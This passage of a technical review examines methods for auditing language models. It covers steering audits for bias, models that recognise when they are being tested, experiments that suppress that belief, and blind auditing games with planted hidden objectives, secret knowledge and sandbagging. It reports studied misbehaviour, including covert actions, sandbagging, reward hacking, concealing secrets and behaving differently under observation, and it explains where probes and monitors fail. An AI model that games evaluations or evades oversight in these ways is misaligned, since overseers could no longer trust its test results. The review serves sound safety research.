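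He and colleagues tested 223 claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough" on seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They established 220, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no smaller set would do takes much more work, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. Skipping the formal test and measuring success on a batch of prompts is also risky. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this shortcut still accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts.

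In each of five models, researchers found a single direction in the activations whose removal cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. They needed no more than 200 interventions per model to establish that such a direction existed. An auditor could report from this that anyone with the weights can switch off most refusals. That finding would stand even if other directions had the same effect, but because they might, the auditor could not report that blocking this one direction would make the model's refusals secure.

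Similarly, one successful intervention on the loan model can show that a representation of sex is able to affect its decisions. Finding a circuit that does not use sex would not show that the model doesn't, because another circuit might use it.

### An audit for bias by steering

Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used steering to look for gender and racial bias in four simulated tasks: credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnosis. They tested three general-purpose open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a specialised model for law, finance or medicine where one suited the task.

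For credit scoring, they began with the requirement that an applicant's gender should not affect the result. They turned 1,000 applicant profiles from a German dataset into text and removed any mention of gender. From a separate set of sentences containing gender stereotypes, they computed a direction *v* that runs from masculine to feminine in the model's activations. They then replaced each applicant's activation *h* with

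*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*,

where *u* is *v* scaled to length 1 and *ρ* is how far *h* already lies along that direction from a neutral point. Subtracting *ρu* removes the gender signal that the profile carries, and *λv* adds a chosen amount. Cyberey and colleagues varied *λ* from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, recorded the probability that the model called the applicant a bad risk, and fitted a straight line. A slope near zero would mean that the model met the requirement.

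Their black-box baseline used the same profiles but stated the applicant's gender as male or female. To check which method was right when the two disagreed, they ran another test that needs only queries. They left gender out and gave each applicant a first name, using US records of how many girls and boys receive each name. The table gives the results in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as better risks than men.

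| Model | Steering, with two different vectors | Gender stated | Names given to one sex only | Names at least 90% one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.1 and −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.4 and −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2 and −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.7 and −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

For Llama, stating the gender made less than 1 point of difference, but steering suggested a substantial bias, and the most strongly gendered names confirmed it. For the finance model, the baseline showed bias in the opposite direction from steering and names. In admissions and medicine, however, both methods mostly found differences below 1 point.

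Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether steering affected anything other than gender. They calculated how much of the variation in the credit predictions came from each of the other main facts in a profile, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

There is stronger evidence that the bias exists, and for its direction, than for its size. The steering figure is a change per unit of *λ*, while the others are differences between two groups, so they are not strictly on the same scale. For Llama, the difference measured with names is close to the steering figure only when each name belongs exclusively to one sex. When the test includes names that belong to one sex at least 90 per cent of the time, the difference falls to 1.3 points, which is probably closer to what most applicants would experience.

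In the simulated trials, steering wrongly predicted the effect of stating the defendant's race in the prompt. The models had to decide from a short statement whether to convict a defendant. Steering towards "black" made all four models more likely to convict, by 2 to 20 points. But the same models were 6 to 15 points less likely to convict when the prompt said the defendant was black than when it said the defendant was white. A model that has learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race could behave like this, since steering changes the model's representation of race without mentioning race in the prompt. For the legal model, the steering effect also depended heavily on the texts used to derive the steering direction. It was 20 points with one set of texts and 5 with another.

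An intervention can also put a model into a state that no input produces. In the XOR network, overwriting *b* while the inputs are (1, 1) can give *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. The network then outputs 2, which it never does without intervention. In a large model, such a state may activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and the auditor would then be measuring behavior that never occurs in use. The risk grows with the size of the change. Cyberey and colleagues set the range of *λ* using sentences about gender, and they acknowledge that these may not represent the inputs in a real audit.

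An auditor can therefore use steering to decide what to test, then check whether realistic inputs produce the same effect. In the credit task, a test with names confirmed the effect. Anyone with query access could have run that test, but Cyberey and colleagues had a reason to run it because steering had contradicted their first black-box result.

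## Testing models that can tell they are being tested

A test with realistic inputs, such as the first names in the credit task, shows how a model treats real cases only if the model treats test cases the same way. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, may treat the two differently. If a model behaves well in a test it may have recognised, the auditor can conclude only that it behaves well when it suspects a test.

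Suppose a model does something harmful in 5 per cent of real tasks of a certain kind, never does it when it suspects a test, and recognises 80 per cent of tests. The auditor will measure a rate of 1 per cent, and more tests of the same kind will make that figure more precise but bring it no closer to 5 per cent. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero. In terms of Srivastava's theorem, real use would then be the trigger, so *p* would be 0, *q* would be 1, and the bound on the auditor's error would stay at *L*/4 however many queries the auditor sent. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues more generally that as long as anything in a test reveals that it is a test, no finite record of behaviour in tests can distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it is observed.

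Evaluation awareness has already made some test results unusable. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of three tests of extreme misconduct, including blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's output had often included statements that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real situation of that kind. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for much the same reason.

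An auditor who knew which runs the model took to be tests could exclude them, provided the remaining runs were typical. Auditors therefore try to measure the model's suspicion that it is being tested and to find out whether that suspicion changes its behavior.

### Suspicions that the model states

An auditor who can read the raw chain of thought can count how often the model writes that it may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports such remarks in 1 or 2 per cent of runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, also studied an experimental model with OpenAI, and found that the share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run. The later version also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

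If a model rarely says it is being tested, it may rarely suspect a test, or it may suspect one and not say so. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute showing that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An auditor who counted only those statements would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

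The count also varies between models released a few months apart. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, though with only modest effects on behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a level of stated awareness similar to that of earlier models.

An auditor with only query access can check whether awareness changes behaviour by telling the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative, as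 peralice acknowledges, and the line may have worked partly as a hint to behave. Telling a model about the test also doesn't show an auditor how often the model would work this out for itself.

### Editing the reasoning

An auditor who can change the chain of thought, as well as read it, can test whether a stated suspicion affects what follows. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3. They measured how often the model took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people it was working for. In one experiment, they started with reasoning that mentioned a test and removed the mention. In the other, they started with reasoning that did not mention a test and inserted a passage that did, taken from another transcript. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives the results:

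| Edit | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about a test removed | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Reasoning about a test inserted | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing the suspicion raised the rate almost exactly to that of transcripts that had never contained any. Inserting suspicion closed only about half of the gap. Hobbhahn does not know why the effect is partial, but suggests that the model may weigh several goals, or that deleting the visible text leaves some of the suspicion in the activations. The inserted passages may also have fitted poorly into reasoning the model had written for another purpose.

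These edits are better evidence of cause than a count, because they change the suspicion but not the task. But any edit also changes the text in other ways. A useful control would remove or insert passages of the same length about something else. If the rate of covert actions changed just as much, the suspicion would not be the explanation. The method also can't remove a suspicion that the model never wrote down.

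### Suspicions in the activations

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for signs that the model is treating a scenario as a test, even when its output doesn't mention this. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, using conversations from automated audits in which another language model placed it in invented scenarios. Anthropic first discarded conversations whose set-up mentioned evaluation or monitoring. An activation verbaliser then described the model's internal state at the start of each of its turns, and a grader checked these descriptions for signs that the model was treating the scenario as a test.

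Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6 per cent of turns and could not classify another 9.4 per cent. The 7.6 per cent breaks down as follows:

| | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Verbaliser showed awareness, model did not state it | 6.5% |
| Model stated awareness, verbaliser did not show it | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model therefore stated its awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns, and the verbaliser missed about three-quarters of those. It may have missed them because Anthropic read the activations only at the start of a turn, before the model had begun to reason. Whatever the reason, 6.5 per cent could be an underestimate. The figure also depends on whether one counts turns or conversations, as 28.7 per cent of conversations contained at least some unspoken awareness.

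False alarms, on the other hand, would inflate the figure. As a check, Anthropic applied the verbaliser to about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found awareness in seven, or 0.3 per cent. That is far below the rate in the audits, but the audits involve much higher stakes than most coding, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms may be more common in real conversations with high stakes. A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

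Apollo Research also cites a later figure of 16 per cent for unspoken awareness, which Anthropic obtained with natural language autoencoders. The 6.5 per cent figure came from a different procedure, so the higher figure does not show that awareness rose.

The newest figures are higher again. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43 per cent of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that readings of the model's internals connect its belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice. A language model infers that connection from the readings, and nobody changes the belief to see whether the choice changes too. In *Would this change your answer?*, such tools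 did not help to predict what causes a behaviour, so the connection is best treated as a hypothesis. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A test can overstate a danger as well as understate it, because a model that thinks a scenario is fake may do things it would avoid in real use. In concerning transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model apparently recognised a test, never said so and behaved well. In other cases, it apparently recognised a test of whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway.

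### Suppressing the belief

Anthropic has also tried to remove the model's belief that it is being tested and rerun the tests. It recorded activations for pairs of prompts, one about a test and one not, and took the difference as a direction. It then subtracted that direction from the model's activations at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of a typical activation's size. This was roughly the most it could apply before outputs started to degenerate. As a control, it suppressed directions from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

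The table compares the results that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 with those that Anthropic reported for an early version of Mythos Preview.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Directions suppressed | Four | Three |
| Directions with a clear effect on misconduct | One | All three |
| Largest increases | Helping with misuse; obeying harmful instructions from the operator | Helping with misuse |
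| Smaller increases | Seeking power; deceiving users | Obeying harmful instructions from the operator; deceiving users |
| Misconduct compared with older models running normally | More than Opus 4.5, less than Sonnet 4.5 | Less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

The effects were moderate in both models, and the train sentences had much less effect. Even with suppression, no Mythos Preview transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7 and found a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception. The white-box analysis section of the Mythos 5.1 system card describes readings of the model's internals but no experiment of this kind.

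These results suggest that ordinary tests somewhat understate how readily the models would help with misuse. Anthropic offers another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. An absurdly villainous request looks like a test whoever sends it. If the model would also suspect a test when it received such a request in real use, then suppressing that suspicion removes a working safeguard, and the original test was accurate.

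Suppression made no difference on other tests. Opus 4.6 almost never resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed anyone, with or without suppression. Its scores on biology questions did not rise either, so Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging on them. But the model may have still treated the blackmail scenario as a test, because an activation oracle detected signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts even after suppression.

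That share is also hard to interpret. Anthropic read 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if at least one reading suggested awareness. False alarms add up, as they do for a probe that scores every step of a task. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per token, the oracle would flag 64 per cent of transcripts even if the model was never aware of being tested.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

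In May 2026, Apollo Research, with the auditing institute AVERI, used this evidence to argue that outside evaluators need deeper access. Chain-of-thought monitoring misses unspoken awareness, and a model that can both deceive and recognise tests might look harmless until its release. Apollo Research therefore asks for three things:

- Evaluators should receive at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations.
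- If a developer steers a model to reduce its awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outside evaluators should generally get the same kinds of access as the developer's own, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

The demand for equal access is the easiest to justify. If a developer supports a safety claim with a steering experiment, nobody can check the claim independently without being able to steer the model. Apollo Research goes further and says that evaluators must assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This is a reasonable precaution, but it is too strong as a description, since Fable 5.1 cheated almost as often when told about the test. The o3 experiments also needed only grey-box access, in the form of the ability to edit reasoning. Apollo Research tests models for developers,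 so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

Evaluators with white-box access would also have to show that a probe or steering direction corresponds to the model's belief about being tested, rather than to something that usually accompanies tests. Anthropic has not solved this problem.

### Separating the belief from the style of a test

Test prompts tend to be tidy, self-contained and oddly dramatic, and a probe can learn to recognise any of these features. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing real use, all for the same task, and computed a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Noël then measured how well each direction separated test questions from real requests in four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. When the announcement of a test stayed the same and the description of real use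 changed, the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated the two was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 for three different descriptions. A researcher could therefore have reported that larger models are either more aware of tests or less aware, depending on the description used.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Adding more test questions would help little, because the models rank differently under different wordings. Noël also found that a direction with no information about evaluation could reproduce a substantial part of published scores. The usual test set contrasts artificial multiple-choice questions with real users' requests, and the two are easy to tell apart by their form.

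Heidari and colleagues found that a probe could separate benchmark questions from real conversations in six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. But the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Steering along the probe's direction made models mention tests more often, though at high strengths one model returned empty answers.

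Steering can also change how a model behaves in unexpected ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a model complied with harmful requests more often when steered towards "evaluation" and less often when steered towards "deployment". Steering in random directions had no effect, so the result was not just general disruption. It does not fit the simple view that a model behaves better because it suspects a test, although Anthropic saw the reverse effects.

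Several controls would help to separate these possibilities:

| Possible problem | Control experiment |
|---|---|
| The probe recognises a particular wording | Build it from many wordings of both kinds of prompt, and report every score |
| The probe recognises a format | Rewrite test questions as ordinary conversations, and real requests as test questions |
| Steering disrupts the model generally | Steer with unrelated directions of the same size, and check performance on ordinary tasks |
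| Steering removes caution about harm | Steer the model on real attempts at misuse |
| Steering fails to remove the belief | Steer a model with a planted behaviour that appears only when it believes it is in real use |

Anthropic has used unrelated directions as controls. Real attempts at misuse would test Anthropic's alternative explanation, though only a developer is likely to have enough of them. If the model suspects a test about as often in real attempts as in simulated ones, its suspicion is part of how it handles misuse, and the simulated tests are a fair guide to its behavior in real attempts. If it rarely suspects a test in real attempts, but suppressing the direction associated with suspicion still makes it comply, that direction must affect something other than suspicion.

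The planted behaviour would show how far the auditor can trust a negative result. If suppression fails to bring out a behaviour the auditor knows is there, the near-zero blackmail rates under suppression are weak evidence of how the model would act in a real situation.

Developers can also try to train the awareness away. Santos-Grueiro trained open models to make tests and real use harder to distinguish by applying a probe to their activations. This reduced misconduct that depended on the difference, but in some cases the probe could still distinguish the two, and Santos-Grueiro claims no guarantee. Hobbhahn worries that any such method could hide awareness without reducing it. For example, if a model were trained to stop mentioning tests, its chain of thought would show less awareness even if the model still behaved differently whenever it recognised a test.

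## Blind tests of auditors with and without access to internals

Nobody has a full list of what is wrong with an ordinary model, so auditing one is a poor test of the auditor. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors, who may be people or language models, try to discover it. The first team can then score the auditors and compare those who had access to the weights with those who did not.

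### One objective behind many odd habits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. This objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and the model also learned not to reveal it. Four teams tried to identify the objective. The three with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

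The result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that interpretability tools helped auditors win earlier rounds of this game by leading them back to the training data that had caused the habits. A team with the data and no weights might have done as well. Only one team had to rely on queries, so its failure may reflect how that team worked rather than the limits of querying.

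Anthropic later repeated the game with a language model as the auditor and no access to the training data. The auditor found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could use an activation verbaliser, and in fewer than 3 per cent when it could not, even with other interpretability tools. The verbaliser therefore helped even without the training data, but the auditor still usually failed.

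### Secrets that a model uses but denies

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. Some models gave hints about a secret word, some followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and some answered every question as if the user were a particular sex. The auditor was a small language model that read a single exchange and the output of one technique, then guessed the secret. It had one guess at the word or the user's sex and five at the instruction. Another language model scored the closest of the five.

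The most successful black-box techniques were writing the opening of the model's answer and making the model write the user's next message. The white-box techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The table shows how well these techniques worked when the prompt was a direct request for the secret.

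| Secret | Writing an opening or the user's message | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|
| A word | Little success | Little success |
| An encoded instruction | Over 90% | Better than the exchange alone, but less successful than the black-box techniques |
| The user's sex | Over 90% | Better than the exchange alone, but less successful than the black-box techniques |

The secret word was hard to get because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language, with a suitable opening, noticeably raised the success rate.

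White-box techniques did better on ordinary questions, where the model needed its secret to answer. The extra information significantly improved the auditor's guesses on these questions in most settings. The same information taken from the model before training didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the trained model's activations did contain the secrets. But when asked for a secret directly, a model can refuse without using it, and the activations may then contain no trace of it. An auditor who suspects that a model knows something should therefore record its activations during a task that requires the knowledge, not only while the model denies having it.

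These secrets were also fairly easy to find by other means. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable language model might have uncovered them through a longer conversation alone.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, which Taylor and colleagues describe, included harmless models because an auditor can catch every underperforming model by accusing all of them. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which scored below their true ability on some tests unless a trigger appeared in the input. Of the three harmless models, two had distracting habits and one was a small model with extra layers that only made it look larger.

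The auditors, another three or four people, had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, they had to assign at least 90 per cent to both sandbagging models and at most 50 per cent to each harmless one, and give evidence that a referee could follow. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. In the second, they had 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

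| Model | Sandbagging? | Auditors' estimate, first phase | Auditors' estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforms on many tests | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Underperforms on one test | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Has odd phrasing | No | 92% | 92% |
| Switches languages | No | 91% | 49% |
| Has extra layers | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model after the first phase and two after the second. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the game provides no evidence that the auditors could tell the groups apart overall. Their estimates were probably more extreme than their real opinions, because the rules rewarded confidence.

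Reading transcripts misled the auditors in both directions. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that the only model fit for release was the one that was in fact underperforming on many tests. They were also 95 per cent sure that the model with extra layers was sandbagging, although it was otherwise identical to the harmless model they had for comparison. They had expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they took ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Changing the prompt was no more reliable, because harmless models often improved as much as sandbagging ones.

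The probes provided the better evidence. On the model that underperformed widely, deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them. They had reason for doubt, since the probes also reacted to double negatives, a habit that the other team had planted because it expected this effect. On the second sandbagging model, the final-layer probe did not work. The auditors noticed this when they told the model to underperform and the probe's scores did not rise. Anyone can run this check before relying on a probe.

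Fine-tuning the first sandbagging model on a single correct solution raised its scores sharply on several tests, which changed the auditors' minds about it. The second underperformed only on a hacking test that required tools, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train it on that kind of task. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Supplying the trigger raised it by only 13, so the gain from training would have revealed the sandbagging but overstated the hidden ability. Training on other tests didn't help because the model underperformed so selectively.

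The rules make it hard to compare black-box with white-box methods. The team that built the models could train them against the black-box monitoring it expected, but it could not train them against probes. It could only add behaviors that it thought would confuse the probes. The probes may have performed better partly because of this restriction. Taylor and colleagues do not claim to have measured detection rates, since they had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of which were simpler ones from a practice round.

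### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the auditor, which allowed thousands of runs. They planted 14 behaviours, from flattery to a hidden political loyalty, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. One model for each combination made 56 in total.

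The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and change its instructions, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
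|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes a varied set of prompts, sends them all and returns the answers. The three techniques were useless to the agent without this helper, which made them the best tools in the comparison.

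White-box tools helped with only one of the four groups of models. The next table gives the average for five of these tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

| How the models were trained | White-box tools, compared with chat alone | Text completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | 86.6% |
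| Documents, stronger training against confession | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Conversations, weaker training against confession | About the same, near 34% | A modest gain |
| Conversations, stronger training against confession | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points higher |

The tools included in this average performed very differently. In the group where white-box tools helped, steering towards honesty scored about 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 per cent. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little in any group.

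The scoring is generous to the agent. An auditor who put flattery on every list would succeed with every model that had planted flattery, and learn nothing. A right guess could also come with nine wrong ones at no penalty, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure how well a tool produces leads, not how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, false accusations accounted for three of the four errors in the first phase.

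Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the weights in another way in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known behaviours, then trained a small set of additional weights, the adapter, to make each version describe its own behaviour when asked. They could attach the same adapter to other models derived from Llama 3.3 70B. With it, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. The adapter's result is about level with the 58.0 per cent that the current version of AuditBench reports for its best black-box tool.

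The adapter also gave some evidence about models from the earlier games. On a copy of the model with the hidden objective, its answers revealed 16 of 52 planted habits, while the unmodified model's answers revealed two. None of the adapter's answers identified the objective that linked the habits. On the two sandbagging models, 33.0 per cent of its answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8 per cent of its answers on AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. An auditor could use such answers to decide which models to test further, but not to conclude that a model is sandbagging.

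Many audits would also be harder for the adapter than AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues normally train it on a version of the model that does not yet have the behaviour, but an auditor who receives only a finished commercial model would have to start from one that already does. When two behaviours were already in the starting model, the adapter described them in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, down from 22 to 26 per cent.

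### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested on their own but did not help the agent name the behaviour. The agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could drop the chat format, it never did. When it could write the opening of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper solved this problem by trying many different inputs itself, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

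Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as a desire for self-preservation. They therefore missed behaviours that an ordinary conversation would have revealed. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

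An auditing agent can have relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a relevant clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misinterpreted black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model whose enthusiasm grew during a conversation, but the agent reported this as excessive eagerness to please.

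When the agent followed up a lead, a tool could help a lot. With chat alone, the agent exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it did so in 8, because the autoencoder showed features for regulation and criticism of government and the agent then asked about AI policy. The agent exposed the bias in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 when it used text completion with a helper.

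No white-box tool helped with a model that praised the work of one company's researchers but treated everyone else normally. Having the model write user messages, with a helper, exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in the two groups with weaker training against confessing. The invented users tended to say they worked for that company, so the agent knew which condition to test.

### Comparing tools instead of access

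The AuditBench results rank tools, which is only indirect evidence about the value of access. The three best black-box tools all need some control over the text format, which many commercial chat services do not allow. An auditor who can only hold conversations is in the same position as the agent that succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs, although a helper that writes varied ordinary questions might raise that rate.

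The white-box tools may also have been used on less informative prompts. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles read activations from 50 general questions, whereas the helpers could write new prompts based on a hint from the agent. Experiments by Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this matters, since activations were most revealing when the model was using its secret. Sheshadri and colleagues also adjusted their tools on 12 models that all had the weaker training against confession, which may partly explain why white-box tools did better with that training than with the stronger kind.

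A fairer test would hold the queries constant. *Pando* (2026) does this with models that follow a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions. Every auditor sees the same ten inputs and decisions, and some also see a white-box tool's output for those inputs. Each then predicts the model's decisions in new cases, so a difference in accuracy can be attributed to the tool. However, the test leaves out choosing what to ask, which is much of what a real auditor does.

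The ranking may not last, because both the tools and the agents are improving. Bazzani and Mossing made activation verbalisers more useful in tasks modelled on audits by letting them read several layers and tokens together. Sheshadri and colleagues chose Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model at the time, and expect that better agents may need less help to use a tool well. A stronger agent could write varied prompts without a helper, which would improve the results for chat alone. It could also extract more information from long, noisy readings of the model's internals. The AuditBench results do not show which gain would be larger.

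### Traces left by planting a behaviour

All these games rely on the assumption that a planted behaviour resembles one that arises in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a reason to doubt this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, and their original versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations. They then translated these differences into words and used them to steer the model.

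The results clearly reflected the subject of the training, although the web text was unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced words about cooking. An auditing agent that saw these results and could also ask five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no access to activations did so for 39 per cent of them.

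Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing baking whatever the input. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, their agents could no longer identify even the broad subject on average. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. The method also requires comparing the model with its original version, which an outside auditor of a commercial model may not have.

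Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft. They had trained their secret-word models on very little besides the word, and white-box techniques looked unrealistically effective. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret material, and the table above shows results from the retrained models.

Adding unrelated data does not reliably solve this problem, though. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours in two small open models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, then measured how well four white-box methods could reveal it. The results varied widely with the training method. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour much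 harder to find in two and much easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

Inserting the behaviour into the data for one of the original training stages was the most realistic method, and it often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Teaching the behaviour to a second model through the first model's answers also made it harder to find. Activation oracles found the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of trials on directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of trials on models taught through another model's answers.

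A clean audit can therefore seem to be stronger or weaker evidence depending on which planted model was used to test the tool. If a tool finds a behaviour in 41 per cent of attempts and never raises a false alarm, one attempt that finds nothing reduces the odds that the behaviour is present by a factor of 1.7. At 16 per cent, the factor is only 1.2. Szablewski and colleagues tested models with about one billion weights and no dangerous behaviours, so neither rate should be assumed to hold for a commercial model. An auditor who quotes a detection rate should give the range across several ways of planting the behaviour.

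Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that narrow training may damage a model in ways that a test of the planted behaviour doesn't reveal. They compare two models that both show their planted behaviour 71 per cent of the time, but one converses normally and the other repeats itself. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed more about those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

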